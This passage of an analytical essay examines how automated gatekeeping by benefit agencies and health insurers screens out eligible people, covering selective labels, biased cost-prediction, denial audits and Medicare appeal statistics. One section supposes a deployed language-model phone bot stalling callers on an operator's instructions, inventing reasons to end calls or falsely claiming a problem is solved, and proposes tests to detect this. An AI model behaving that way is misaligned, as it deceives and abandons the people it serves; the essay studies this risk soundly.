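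In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li compared areas whose nearest Social Security office had closed with areas whose nearest office would close later. This helps rule out the possibility that areas with closures were already different from those without. After a closure, applications for disability benefits in the surrounding area fell 10% and the number of recipients fell 16%. The losses were greatest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

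If hassle mainly deterred people with weak claims, awards should have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. For illustration, an area with 1,000 applications and 400 awards before the closure would have 900 applications and 336 awards after it. If the only change was in who applied, 64 of the 100 people who dropped out would have qualified, compared with 40% of applicants before. Some of the 64 may instead have applied without an employee's help and been rejected because their forms were incomplete. In either case, the extra difficulty kept out people who were eligible under the programme's rules.

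Deshpande and Li found that congestion at the neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey, so their study is relevant to phone queues, where nobody travels.

I suspect the two results differ largely because of who does the work. A clinic usually handles the paperwork for a restricted drug, and there is often a substitute. A disability applicant has to make the claim while living with the disability, and has no second programme to switch to. For complicated problems, the SSA's phone line is closer to the disability case. For simple ones, the bot may reduce hassle, since a caller can check a claim at midnight without waiting. Neither study measured an AI gatekeeper, so its net effect on who gets benefits is still an open question.

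### Why cheaper checks can mean more checks

An institution deciding whether to ask claimants for something compares the expected savings with its own costs, which don't include the claimants' time. Suppose an extra identity check would prevent an average of $5 in improper payments per claim, but would cost the agency $20 in staff time and each claimant $15 in time and travel. The agency wouldn't require it. If software then cuts the agency's cost to $1, the check saves it a net $4 per claim, so it has reason to check everyone. Over a million claims, the agency gains $4 million and claimants lose $15 million.

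Some of the $5 may not be prevented fraud. If some genuine claimants fail the check and give up, the money they don't receive also looks like savings unless someone identifies them.

The SSA tried something like this in April 2025. It planned to hold claims made by phone for three days while an algorithm looked for signs of fraud. According to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, the system flagged two claims out of more than 110,000 as potentially fraudulent and slowed the processing of claims by 25%. At three days each, 110,000 claims add up to 330,000 days of waiting, or 165,000 days per flagged claim. The check might also have deterred some fraudsters from calling, which these figures don't measure. The agency dropped the check soon after it began, so this case also shows that an institution can notice when a check causes too much delay.

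A separate automated check on changes to bank details requires people to prove their identity at an office if it detects something unusual. KFF Health News reported the agency's estimate that this would affect about 5.8 million people and cost the government nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time. That is about $200 per person, in addition to whatever each person spends on getting to the office, at an agency that was losing thousands of employees.

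AI can also reduce the burden on claimants. A clinic that drafts its requests with AI can answer more questions, and a chatbot can help a benefit applicant understand a form. But AI can't take an 84-year-old to Anchorage. It also helps most for people with a good device and the confidence to use it, so making questions easier for some people to answer could lead an institution to ask more of everyone.

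### When a language model answers the phone

A bot with 74 stock answers can frustrate callers, but a language model composes its own replies, so it could invent a reason for them to hang up. It could also detect that a caller is in danger when no menu option fits. Its behaviour depends partly on the institution that deploys it and partly on how its developer trained it to handle conflicts between that institution and the public.

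Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Under it, Claude should generally follow the instructions of an "operator", a business that builds on Claude, if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. An insurer can therefore limit Claude to questions about claims. But operators aren't supposed to be able to turn Claude against the basic interests of the people it talks to.

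Several protections apply whatever the operator wants. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. When someone's life is at risk, it should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information. It shouldn't manipulate users through tactics such as false urgency, deceive them in ways that harm them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

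OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules rank above the instructions of the developer who deploys the model, and the developer's rank above the user's. By default, the model shouldn't mislead users, and it should encourage someone at risk of suicide to seek help. In one example that is close to a gatekeeper, a developer tells the model never to let a user unsubscribe, and to distract them without admitting that they can't. Under the spec, the model should say that it can't cancel the subscription and suggest contacting customer support, instead of talking about the product's other features.

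A bot that followed these sensible rules would have spared McGing some of his frustration, but the rules work by sending people elsewhere. Someone who wants to cancel a subscription can write to the company or call their bank, but someone whose disability payment has stopped needs the SSA. If every human queue there is full, an honest "I can't help with that" still leaves them without help. Developers can't make staff available by training a model. That takes a staffing decision or a legal duty, such as the right to a human agent that California will introduce in January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

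The model's honesty has a similar limit. Suppose it tells a caller that someone will ring back this afternoon, because the operator's instructions say so, but the system cancels the remaining callbacks at closing time. The model hasn't lied, but its promise was false and the caller has spent the afternoon by the phone. The model would need live information about the queue to do better.

It's also hard to say when an operator's restrictions make a model work against the user. Telling the model to try to solve the problem before transferring the call is normal, but telling it to ask for the document again if the caller requests an agent is stalling. An instruction to ask six more questions first could be careful triage or an attempt to exhaust people. If the model has access to only one conversation, it may have no record that the caller answered the same six questions yesterday.

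Published rules don't show how a model behaves under pressure from an operator, so a regulator or buyer should test that directly. Testers could give the same model three sets of instructions: one that allows transfers freely, one that discourages them and one that forbids them. For each set, people who have been told what problem they have, but not what to say, would make a few hundred calls. Some callers would need only a form, some would have a problem the bot can't solve, and a few would mention an emergency while asking about something else.

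The testers would count how often the model admitted that it couldn't help, gave a route that existed and recognised the emergency. They would also count how often it falsely claimed to have solved a problem. The calls should go through the operator's real phone system, including ten minutes before closing time, because a model can pass every honesty test even if the transfer button doesn't work.

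## Wrongful refusals the system never learns about

An insurer that wrongly approves a spinal injection gets a bill for it. An auditor can check the claim against the medical records and demand the money back. If the insurer wrongly refuses the injection and the patient gives up, there is no claim to check. She may spend the next year in pain or pay for the treatment herself, but the insurer's records look the same as if she had never needed it. This missing information matters more when the insurer uses those records to train or test its software.

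### Learning only from approvals

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and the labels are selective if the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it lets through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as an example. A court finds out whether a released defendant turns up for trial, but it can't find out what a detained defendant would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has the same problem, because a test gives a diagnosis only for the patients who take it. If a triage bot sends a man with an early tumour to a pharmacy, the practice's data may never show that he had one.

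This can preserve a mistake. In a hypothetical example, an insurer trains software to predict whether patients meet its criteria for an injection, treating audits of paid claims as the correct answers. Each year 1,000 patients apply. Of the 900 who had physiotherapy at a clinic, 95% meet the criteria. Of the 100 who did their exercises at home, 70% do. But the original training data included only five home-exercise patients, of whom two qualified. When 70% of a group qualifies, a random sample of five will include two or fewer who qualify about one time in six.

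The software therefore gives home-exercise patients a 40% chance of qualifying. It approves only patients above 50%. To keep the example simple, assume nobody reviews its refusals. Audits find that 855 of its 900 approvals were correct, so it looks 95% accurate. Over all 1,000 patients it is right 88.5% of the time, and it wrongly refuses 70 people a year. After five years of retraining, the insurer has 4,500 new records of clinic patients but still only five of home-exercise patients, so the estimate stays at 40%. By then, 350 people have gone without an injection they were entitled to.

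Retraining would have corrected the estimate if it had started too high instead of too low. Suppose only 30 of the 100 home-exercise patients qualified each year, but four of the first five did. The software would approve all 100, audits would find 70 mistakes, and the next round of retraining would lower the estimate. So even if nobody intends it, retraining tends to remove errors that cost the insurer money while leaving in place those that deny patients care.

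*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows mathematically that a model updated only on the outcomes of cases it approved may never correct its wrongful refusals. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes how whole groups, such as loan applicants without a credit history, can disappear from the training data this way. The lender can't tell which of these applicants would repay because it never lends to any of them.

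Statistical corrections can help. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods for evaluating a system with data from the decisions it is supposed to improve. These methods work best if past decision-makers sometimes approved similar people. An insurer that has approved almost nobody in a group has very little data to correct with.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

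Even an institution that saw everyone's outcomes could train its software to predict the wrong one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, is the founding study of this problem in access to care. It examined commercial software that chose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. Patients below the 55th percentile hadn't asked to join, so they had no refusal to contest.

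The hospital wanted to reach the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

The software predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. The software didn't use race as an input. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty, discrimination and distrust. A model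 that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

To measure the effect on access, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models on the same kind of data with different targets, which is closer to what a developer could do.

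| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made forecasts of spending less accurate, which matters to a payer, but forecasting spending wasn't the programme's purpose. Doctors' judgment had made far less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

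The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

These findings don't show how that product works today, but algorithms still seem to be designed to predict cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, published five years after the original study, states that risk algorithms for these programmes are often designed to predict spending. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review from June 2026, reports that researchers still often use spending or the number of visits as a proxy for health. Neither paper counts the products in use, so we don't know how common the practice is.

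Predicting illness may not be the best alternative either, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones a programme can help most. In a prospective study of Medicaid patients, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* found that choosing people by predicted benefit led to fewer acute care visits than choosing them by predicted risk. The people chosen by predicted benefit tended to be earlier in an illness or to have had a recent problem such as an insurance denial.

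### Learning the payer's habits

Prior authorization still has the selective-labels problem, even though every refused request has a reviewer's decision on file. Insurers have millions of these decisions, which are convenient training data, but software trained on them learns to predict what the payer did, including its wrongful denials.

Stanford HAI warns that such tools can entrench old errors by treating past denials as correct. Similarly, if an insurer has rejected valid appeals, software that predicts whether an appeal will succeed will give similar appeals a poor chance. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, raises a related concern about WISeR, where it isn't clear what data the vendors' systems learn from. Payment records partly reflect where specialists practise and which patients face language barriers, so past payments are a poor guide to what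 Medicare should pay for now.

In 2019, a Medicare Advantage insurer refused a steroid injection for a 66-year-old with a degenerated disc whose neck pain hadn't improved with conservative treatment. The insurer's reason was that the patient wasn't in formal therapy or a home exercise programme and had no plan to complete one. Federal investigators found that Medicare had no such requirement, and the insurer reversed the denial on appeal. A model trained on the insurer's initial decisions would learn the extra requirement as if it were part of the rules. Training on the decisions after appeal would correct the label for this patient, but not for patients who were refused for the same reason and didn't appeal.

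To interpret a vendor's claim of "90% accuracy", a buyer therefore needs to know what the software's decisions were compared with. Suppose 100 home-exercise patients applied for the injection in the past. Reviewers refused 90 of them, the rules entitled 70 of them to it, and 60 of them would have benefited. The table compares software that refuses all 100 with software that approves them all.

| Share of decisions that match | Refuses all 100 | Approves all 100 |
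|---|---|---|
| What earlier reviewers decided | 90% | 10% |
| What the coverage rules require | 30% | 70% |
| What would benefit the patient | 40% | 60% |

A developer who tested only against earlier reviewers would choose the first system. Benefit is also the hardest of these to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that we see a person's outcome under only one of the possible decisions, so a patient who improves after an injection might have improved without it.

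Vendors do judge their software against past human reviews. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how the vendor tests its model on real requests that humans have reviewed, to see whether it performs equally well for different groups of patients. This test is useful for detecting whether the software misreads one group's files more often, but it can't detect whether the human reviewers were already refusing that group too often. Anterior's tool recommends only approval or escalation, but the person who reviews an escalated request may still refuse that group too often.

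### Checking a random sample of denials

The most direct remedy is for independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of denied requests. The Office of Inspector General at HHS, the US health department, used this method in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Investigators collected every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and drew 250 prior-authorization cases, of which 247 were eligible. Coding experts checked the cases against Medicare's rules. Where medical need was in question, a physician read the file, and the investigators counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

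An estimated 13.3% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 1,630 wrongful denials in one week. The insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these within three months, so a study of reversals would have missed most of the wrongful denials. A later HHS Office of Inspector General report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that patients and providers appealed only 18% of refusals of nursing-facility care.

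The 13.3% may be somewhat low, because one physician could confirm a denial but it took three to find a denial medically wrong. But the investigators weren't sure CMS would object to every denial they counted, since its guidance on insurers' own criteria was vague. The study covers decisions by people and software together, so it gives no error rate for AI.

An audit can fix more than the cases in the sample. When the investigators asked about one refused payment, the insurer found a routing error in its software that may have affected 163 other claims.

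The arithmetic of such an audit is simple. If reviewers find that 60 of 400 randomly chosen denials were wrong, the estimate is 60 ÷ 400 = 15%, and the 95% margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points**

The true rate is then probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. A payer that issues 20,000 denials a year would be issuing roughly 2,300 to 3,700 wrongful ones. At an assumed $200 per review, the audit would cost $80,000, or $4 per denial issued. Halving the margin of error would take 1,600 files. Small groups are the main difficulty. If only 40 of the 400 patients have dementia, a 15% error rate among them has a margin of about 11 points.

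Auditors may prefer to check cases where they expect errors, such as those where the software was unsure. This finds more errors per file but distorts the estimated error rate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a system's own scores determine which cases humans audit, a simple average can stay wrong no matter how many cases they audit.

If auditors check uncertain denials at a higher rate than others, they can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each checked file by the number of denials it represents. Suppose the software flags 2,000 of 20,000 denials as uncertain. Auditors check 200 of these and find 60 wrong, then check 200 of the other 18,000 and find 20 wrong. In the combined sample, 80 of 400 denials are wrong, or 20%. But each flagged file checked represents 10 denials and each of the others represents 90, so the estimated number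 of wrongful denials is 60 × 10 + 20 × 90 = 2,400, or 12% of the total. This method works only if every denial has some chance of being selected.

### Who should draw the sample

A vendor that earns money from refusals shouldn't choose which refusals an auditor sees. It could pick the ones that are easy to defend, or keep awkward cases off the list by recording them as "dismissed" or "incomplete". In WISeR, CMS also saves money from refusals, so the inspector general would be a better choice than CMS. The auditor should draw cases from a complete log of requests, including any the vendor dismissed or the clinic abandoned.

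The insurers compiled the lists of denials used in the 2022 study. The inspector general now wants CMS to regularly collect data on every request, which would give auditors a list that the insurers hadn't prepared specifically for them. CMS already checks samples of denials in its annual audits of Medicare Advantage, but as of 2022 it didn't calculate an error rate from them.

The clinicians should also review some approved requests, without knowing what the payer decided. If they know every file is a denial, they may look for reasons to defend or overturn it. Including approvals costs more, but it lets the audit measure wrongful approvals too, which is fairer to the payer. If the audit finds that a patient was wrongly refused, the payer should offer the care. In the 2022 study, one insurer reversed its refusal of a Botox injection for an 82-year-old after the investigators asked for the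 file.

### Following people who left

A sample of denials would still miss people who were never refused, such as Dolores Taylor and the patients a triage bot sent to a pharmacy. To count these people, an auditor has to sample requests that ended without the person getting the service and find out what happened next.

CMS plans a version of this for WISeR. According to Bair, its quality measures include whether patients used alternative services and whether they still had an urgent need. CMS can take these from claims at little cost, but claims contain almost nothing about pain or whether someone can walk to the shops. Bair proposes measuring these outcomes directly. He also wants to know whether clinics stop offering a service because payments arrive late, since that would reduce access without adding any denials.

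Follow-up phone calls can recover some of the missing information, but people who gave up on an earlier call may not answer. Suppose an auditor samples 500 people who left a triage bot without an appointment, reaches 300, and learns that 30 needed urgent care within a month. The rate is 10% among those reached, but for the whole sample it could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 200 needed urgent care, to 46%, if all of them did. Matching the full list with hospital records would narrow that range, though it needs privacy safeguards and a legal basis for sharing the data.

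Follow-up also can't show what would have happened if the system had let these people through. A patient who ends up in hospital after being refused a GP appointment might have ended up there even after seeing a GP.

### Letting some borderline cases through at random

Random release helps operators detect wrongful refusals. The operator admits a small, random share of the people the software would have refused, then observes the results. Computer scientists call this exploration.

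In the earlier example, the insurer could approve 20 of the 100 home-exercise patients in one year. About 14 would turn out to qualify. Counting the original five patients, 16 out of 25 would then have qualified, or 64%, and the software would start approving the group. The insurer would have approved about six patients who didn't qualify, but it would end an error that affects 70 people every year.

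Suppose a triage bot refuses GP appointments to 50,000 patients a year because it estimates their risk of serious illness at between 1% and 2%. The operator gives appointments to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and 30 prove to be seriously ill. That is a rate of 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the bot's estimates are too low. At that rate, almost 1,500 of the other 49,000 patients are also seriously ill. The test would take 1,000 appointments, most of them medically unnecessary.

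Releasing only borderline cases keeps the cost down but misses wrongful refusals the software was confident about. If it had given home-exercise patients a 5% chance of qualifying, they would not have been considered borderline. The operator also needs to release a few of the people the software confidently refused, or have clinicians re-review a sample of those cases.

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) points out that wrong approvals can seriously harm people as well as institutions, and criticises methods that approve large numbers of people at the start just to gather data. A borrower who can't repay a loan may be worse off than if the bank had refused to lend. Unneeded injections and appointments also carry risks.

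A lottery for medical care is easier to defend against charges of unfairness if it only adds approvals. The operator should never refuse someone at random, and it should approve a request without a lottery if it already has good reason to think the patient qualifies. Among patients whose cases are uncertain, a lottery is arguably no less fair than a cut-off that separates a 49% estimate from a 51% one. In prior authorization, the patient and doctor have also chosen the treatment already, and either can still change their mind.

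The scheme should still need approval from an independent ethics committee, which should exclude risky procedures and cases where releasing one patient would take a place from another, and set a rule for stopping early. Patients should know that the service releases some cases at random. GPs shouldn't know which patients were released this way, because they might examine them less carefully. Medicare may pay only for care that is reasonable and necessary, so CMS would probably have to limit release to requests on which qualified reviewers disagree, or ask Congress for wider authority.

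CMS may already have some of the data it needs. Innovaccer planned to approve every WISeR request in Ohio until its software was ready. If it did, CMS could run the finished software on those requests and have independent clinicians review the ones the software wouldn't have approved, without refusing any patients.

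## How appeals work and what they correct

Unlike an audit or a random approval, an appeal can uncover a wrongful refusal only if the patient, or someone acting for her, objects. In Medicare Advantage, which has the most detailed public figures, few people appeal and most of those who do win. These figures can't show that most refusals are wrong.

### From the notice to the court

Suppose a 79-year-old woman is in hospital with a broken hip, and her Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare calls this decision an "organization determination", and the accompanying notice explains how to appeal. The government's guide for patients, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, sets out five levels of appeal. The table gives the limits for care the patient hasn't yet received.

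| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The insurer | 65 days | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 2. Independent review | An outside reviewer | None, because the insurer must forward the case | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge | 60 days | No fixed limit |
| 4. Review of the hearing | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No fixed limit |
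| 5. Lawsuit | A federal district court | 60 days | No fixed limit |

A patient's doctor can file the first appeal for her. She can testify at the hearing, usually by phone or video, before a judge who reviews the facts afresh. In 2026, the dispute must be worth at least $200 to reach a judge and $1,960 to reach a court.

Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days to make the first decision. If a patient files at once, that decision and the first two levels of appeal can take 67 days, and extensions can add more. The urgent track takes up to nine days, which is far better for someone who needs to start walking again. AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a statement from the nursing homes' trade association, cites federal findings that patients who appealed these refusals typically waited six days and 17% waited ten or more.

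If the insurer ends a stay that has already begun, the patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions. Winning may not settle the matter. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the Lokken case alleges that UnitedHealth responded to successful appeals by immediately asking for updated medical records so that it could restart the process.

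### What the 2024 figures can show

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million prior-authorization requests (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

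About 115 of every 1,000 denials went to appeal. Insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. If every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right, between 9% and 98% of all denials were wrongful, depending on how many of the 885 unappealed denials were wrong.

Even the 9% isn't a firm minimum. As KFF points out, an appeal may succeed because the clinic sends a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been correct based on what was in the file.

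The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of June 2019 denials suggests that insurers often reverse denials that weren't wrong. The audit found that 13% of denials were wrongful and that insurers reversed a fifth of those within three months, which is less than 3% of all denials. But over the whole of 2019, insurers reversed about 6% of all denials on appeal. So perhaps half of the reversals concerned denials that the auditors wouldn't have counted as wrong, though the comparison is rough because some reversals take longer than three months.

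An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to the patient's case. If it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees, that counts against its star rating, which people use to choose a plan. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to reverse the few denials that patients contest.

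Appeals succeed much less often in some other parts of Medicare. In traditional Medicare, 28.7% of first-level prior authorization appeals succeeded in 2022. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals*, a study of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, found that few appeals succeeded at independent review. By 2025, about half of the failed appeals were for uses that regulators hadn't approved. Independent reviewers can correct misreadings of the coverage rules, but covering a treatment that the rules exclude requires changing them.

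### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that the Lokken plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict is an overturn rate, and their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* asserts it only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a party believes but can't yet prove. The claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal comes from a study of Affordable Care Act plans in 2021, a different kind of insurance with mostly younger members.

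The HHS Office of Inspector General examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth, which developed nH Predict, processed half of them and denied 14%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

So a reversal rate above 90% is plausible, but it isn't an error rate, because patients appealed only 18% of all nursing-facility denials in that review. If they appealed naviHealth's denials at the same rate, anywhere from 17% to more than 99% of its denials could have been wrong, under the same assumptions as before.

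The 97% figure may not reflect nH Predict's performance. UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool in prior-authorization reviews more than a year earlier. If so, something else led to the denials. The figure is good evidence that naviHealth's first reviews of admissions were unreliable, which is a serious finding, but it can't show how often nH Predict led to a stay ending too early.

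### The 2025 disclosures

A newer federal rule requires insurers to post their prior authorization figures online, starting with those for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these figures from the largest insurers in three markets.

| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
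| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The Medicare Advantage denial rates for 2024 (7.7%) and 2025 (12%) are not directly comparable. The 2024 figures cover all insurers and count every request equally. The 2025 figures cover six large insurers with 69% of members, separate standard requests from urgent ones, and weight each insurer's percentage by its membership.

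The choice of weighting alone can change the combined denial rate substantially. In 2024, UnitedHealth received one request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received three per member and denied 4.2%. If each had a million members, together they would have denied about 254,000 of four million requests, or 6.4%. Weighting the two rates by membership instead gives 8.5%.

No one can use the 2025 data to repeat the calculation that gave 9% to 98%, because insurers had to report only percentages, not how many people appealed. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appeals may have received none. CMS has proposed requiring insurers to report the counts.

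### Two sums

A claimant has reason to appeal when:

**chance of success × value of winning > cost of appealing**

Suppose an insurer approves 10 of the 14 therapy sessions a man has requested. The other four are worth $500 to him, and an appeal would cost him $150 in time and trouble. If his chance of success is 80%, appealing is worth $400 on average, so he should do it. But if he guesses that his chance is 20%, appealing seems worth only $100 and he gives up. The insurer could correct his guess by printing on the denial notice how often its denials are overturned on appeal.

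This assumes the man can appeal if he wants to. Someone who is confused or in severe pain may not be able to, no matter how much is at stake.

The payer's expected saving from a wrongful denial is:

**S × (1 − a × o) − k**

Here *S* is the price of the care, *a* is the chance that the claimant appeals, *o* is the chance that the appeal succeeds, and *k* is the payer's cost of handling the denial. For a stay in a skilled nursing facility, *S* is about $16,000, the average that traditional Medicare paid in 2023. In the inspector general's review, *a* was 18% and *o* was 95%. If we assume *k* is $200, the payer saves about $13,100.

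| Denials appealed | Appeals that succeed | Payer's expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 95% | $13,064 |
| 36% | 95% | $10,328 |
| 36% | 47.5% | $13,064 |
| 100% | 95% | $600 |

The calculation assumes that wrongful denials are appealed and overturned at the same rates as denials in general, and that patients who don't win go without care. It leaves out the cheaper care that the insurer may pay for instead, such as nursing visits at home, and later medical costs. The saving would disappear if patients who went without a stay later cost the insurer an extra $15,800 each on average, for instance because some fell and returned to hospital. Lost members, lawsuits and lower star ratings would also reduce the saving. The calculation shows why a payer might tolerate wrongful denials, but not that any payer issues them deliberately.

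Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often. In this example, the insurer would pay the penalty on only 17% of its wrongful denials, so the penalty would have to reach about $76,000 per reversal to cancel the saving. Such a law could tempt insurers to uphold doubtful denials at the first level of appeal, though the automatic independent review would catch some.

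### Who appeals

The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appeal has risen since 2019, when it was 7.5%. Among large insurers in 2024, it ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. The inspector general's June 2024 reviews show that it also varies by type of care.

| Type of facility | Average price of a stay | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
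|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | $24,000 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

This is roughly what we would expect if claimants weigh what they could win against the trouble of appealing. When more money is at stake, even a weak case is worth appealing, so more people appeal and a smaller share of them win. The pattern was the same in traditional Medicare in 2022, where people appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, but appealed only 1.5% of refusals of certain medical equipment and won 63.9%. A high overturn rate can therefore arise partly because only people with strong cases appealed.

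Three kinds of facility are too few to prove this, and insurers clearly differ in other ways. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the success rate for rehabilitation-hospital appeals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

Institutions do much better at getting denials reversed when their own income is at stake. *Variation in medical claim denials* examined bills for care that providers had already given. Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 20% of inpatient claims but eventually overturned 58.5% of those denials, compared with about 9% of prior-authorization denials in 2024. Claim denials may be easier to reverse, since many may need only a corrected code. But a hospital that has already treated someone also has a strong reason to pursue payment, and staff whose job is to do so.

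Most patients don't have that help. The HealthWell Foundation (2026), a charity that helps people pay for treatment, blames confusing letters, tight deadlines, and the need to understand the policy's small print, collect medical records and cite published studies.

KFF's figures come from insurers' contracts with Medicare rather than from individual patients, so they don't show whether poorer or sicker people appeal less. *Denied*, by Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee, cites a study in which private insurers' denials of preventive care fell disproportionately on people with lower incomes and less education. The study measured who received denials, not who appealed. If the same people also find it harder to appeal, the process corrects the fewest errors for the people most affected by them.

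### AI on both sides

AI can make appeals much cheaper. Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, charges $50, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. If that fee were the only burden, the man who wants four more therapy sessions would appeal even if he thought he had only a 20% chance of winning. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes a free alternative from a nonprofit, Counterforce Health, which also copies state regulators on appeals so they can spot patterns of denials.

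It's less clear that the letters win more appeals. Claimable reports a success rate of about 75%, with no comparison group. That is well above the 43% success rate for Marketplace plan appeals in 2025, but below the 81% for all Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024. Interpreting the company's figure would require knowing what insurance its customers have and which cases it accepts.

AI-written letters have been mixed in quality. In *Large language models to help appeal denied radiotherapy services*, a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, physicians thought letters from the standard versions would speed up appeals, but the models were poor at supporting medical statements with real, relevant research. The more recent *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found the clinical content strong and the administrative parts weak. A letter with a persuasive medical argument may still fail if it lacks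 a required code.

The evidence is stronger for improving the original request, which also spares the patient the wait for an appeal. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* compared 2,403 radiotherapy cases that doctors submitted through an automated platform with 4,148 earlier cases. Initial denials fell from 7.6% to 2.6%. They fell at all seven payers, so any relaxation of insurers' policies in the meantime probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Doctors' use of the main treatments didn't change significantly, which suggests that the platform wasn't simply steering them towards whatever insurers preferred.

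Insurers can automate their side too. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’*, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says he expects this: "Their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth."

The table of payers' savings shows how this could leave patients no better off. If AI letters double the share of denials that patients appeal, from 18% to 36%, the insurer's saving falls by about $2,700. If the insurer's own software then writes rebuttals that halve the number of successful appeals, the saving returns to $13,064. The same number of patients get care as before, but there are twice as many appeals and both sides have paid for software. An insurer could also use the kind of appeal prediction that UnitedHealthcare discussed in 2022, and refuse care more readily when an appeal is unlikely.

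So far, the public evidence of such a contest is mostly indirect. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports in *Denials Management* that providers' initial denial rate rose from 11.41% in 2024 to 11.65% in the first 11 months of 2025, as providers rushed to adopt AI to combat denials. The rise is small and could have many causes, but AI hadn't brought the overall rate down.

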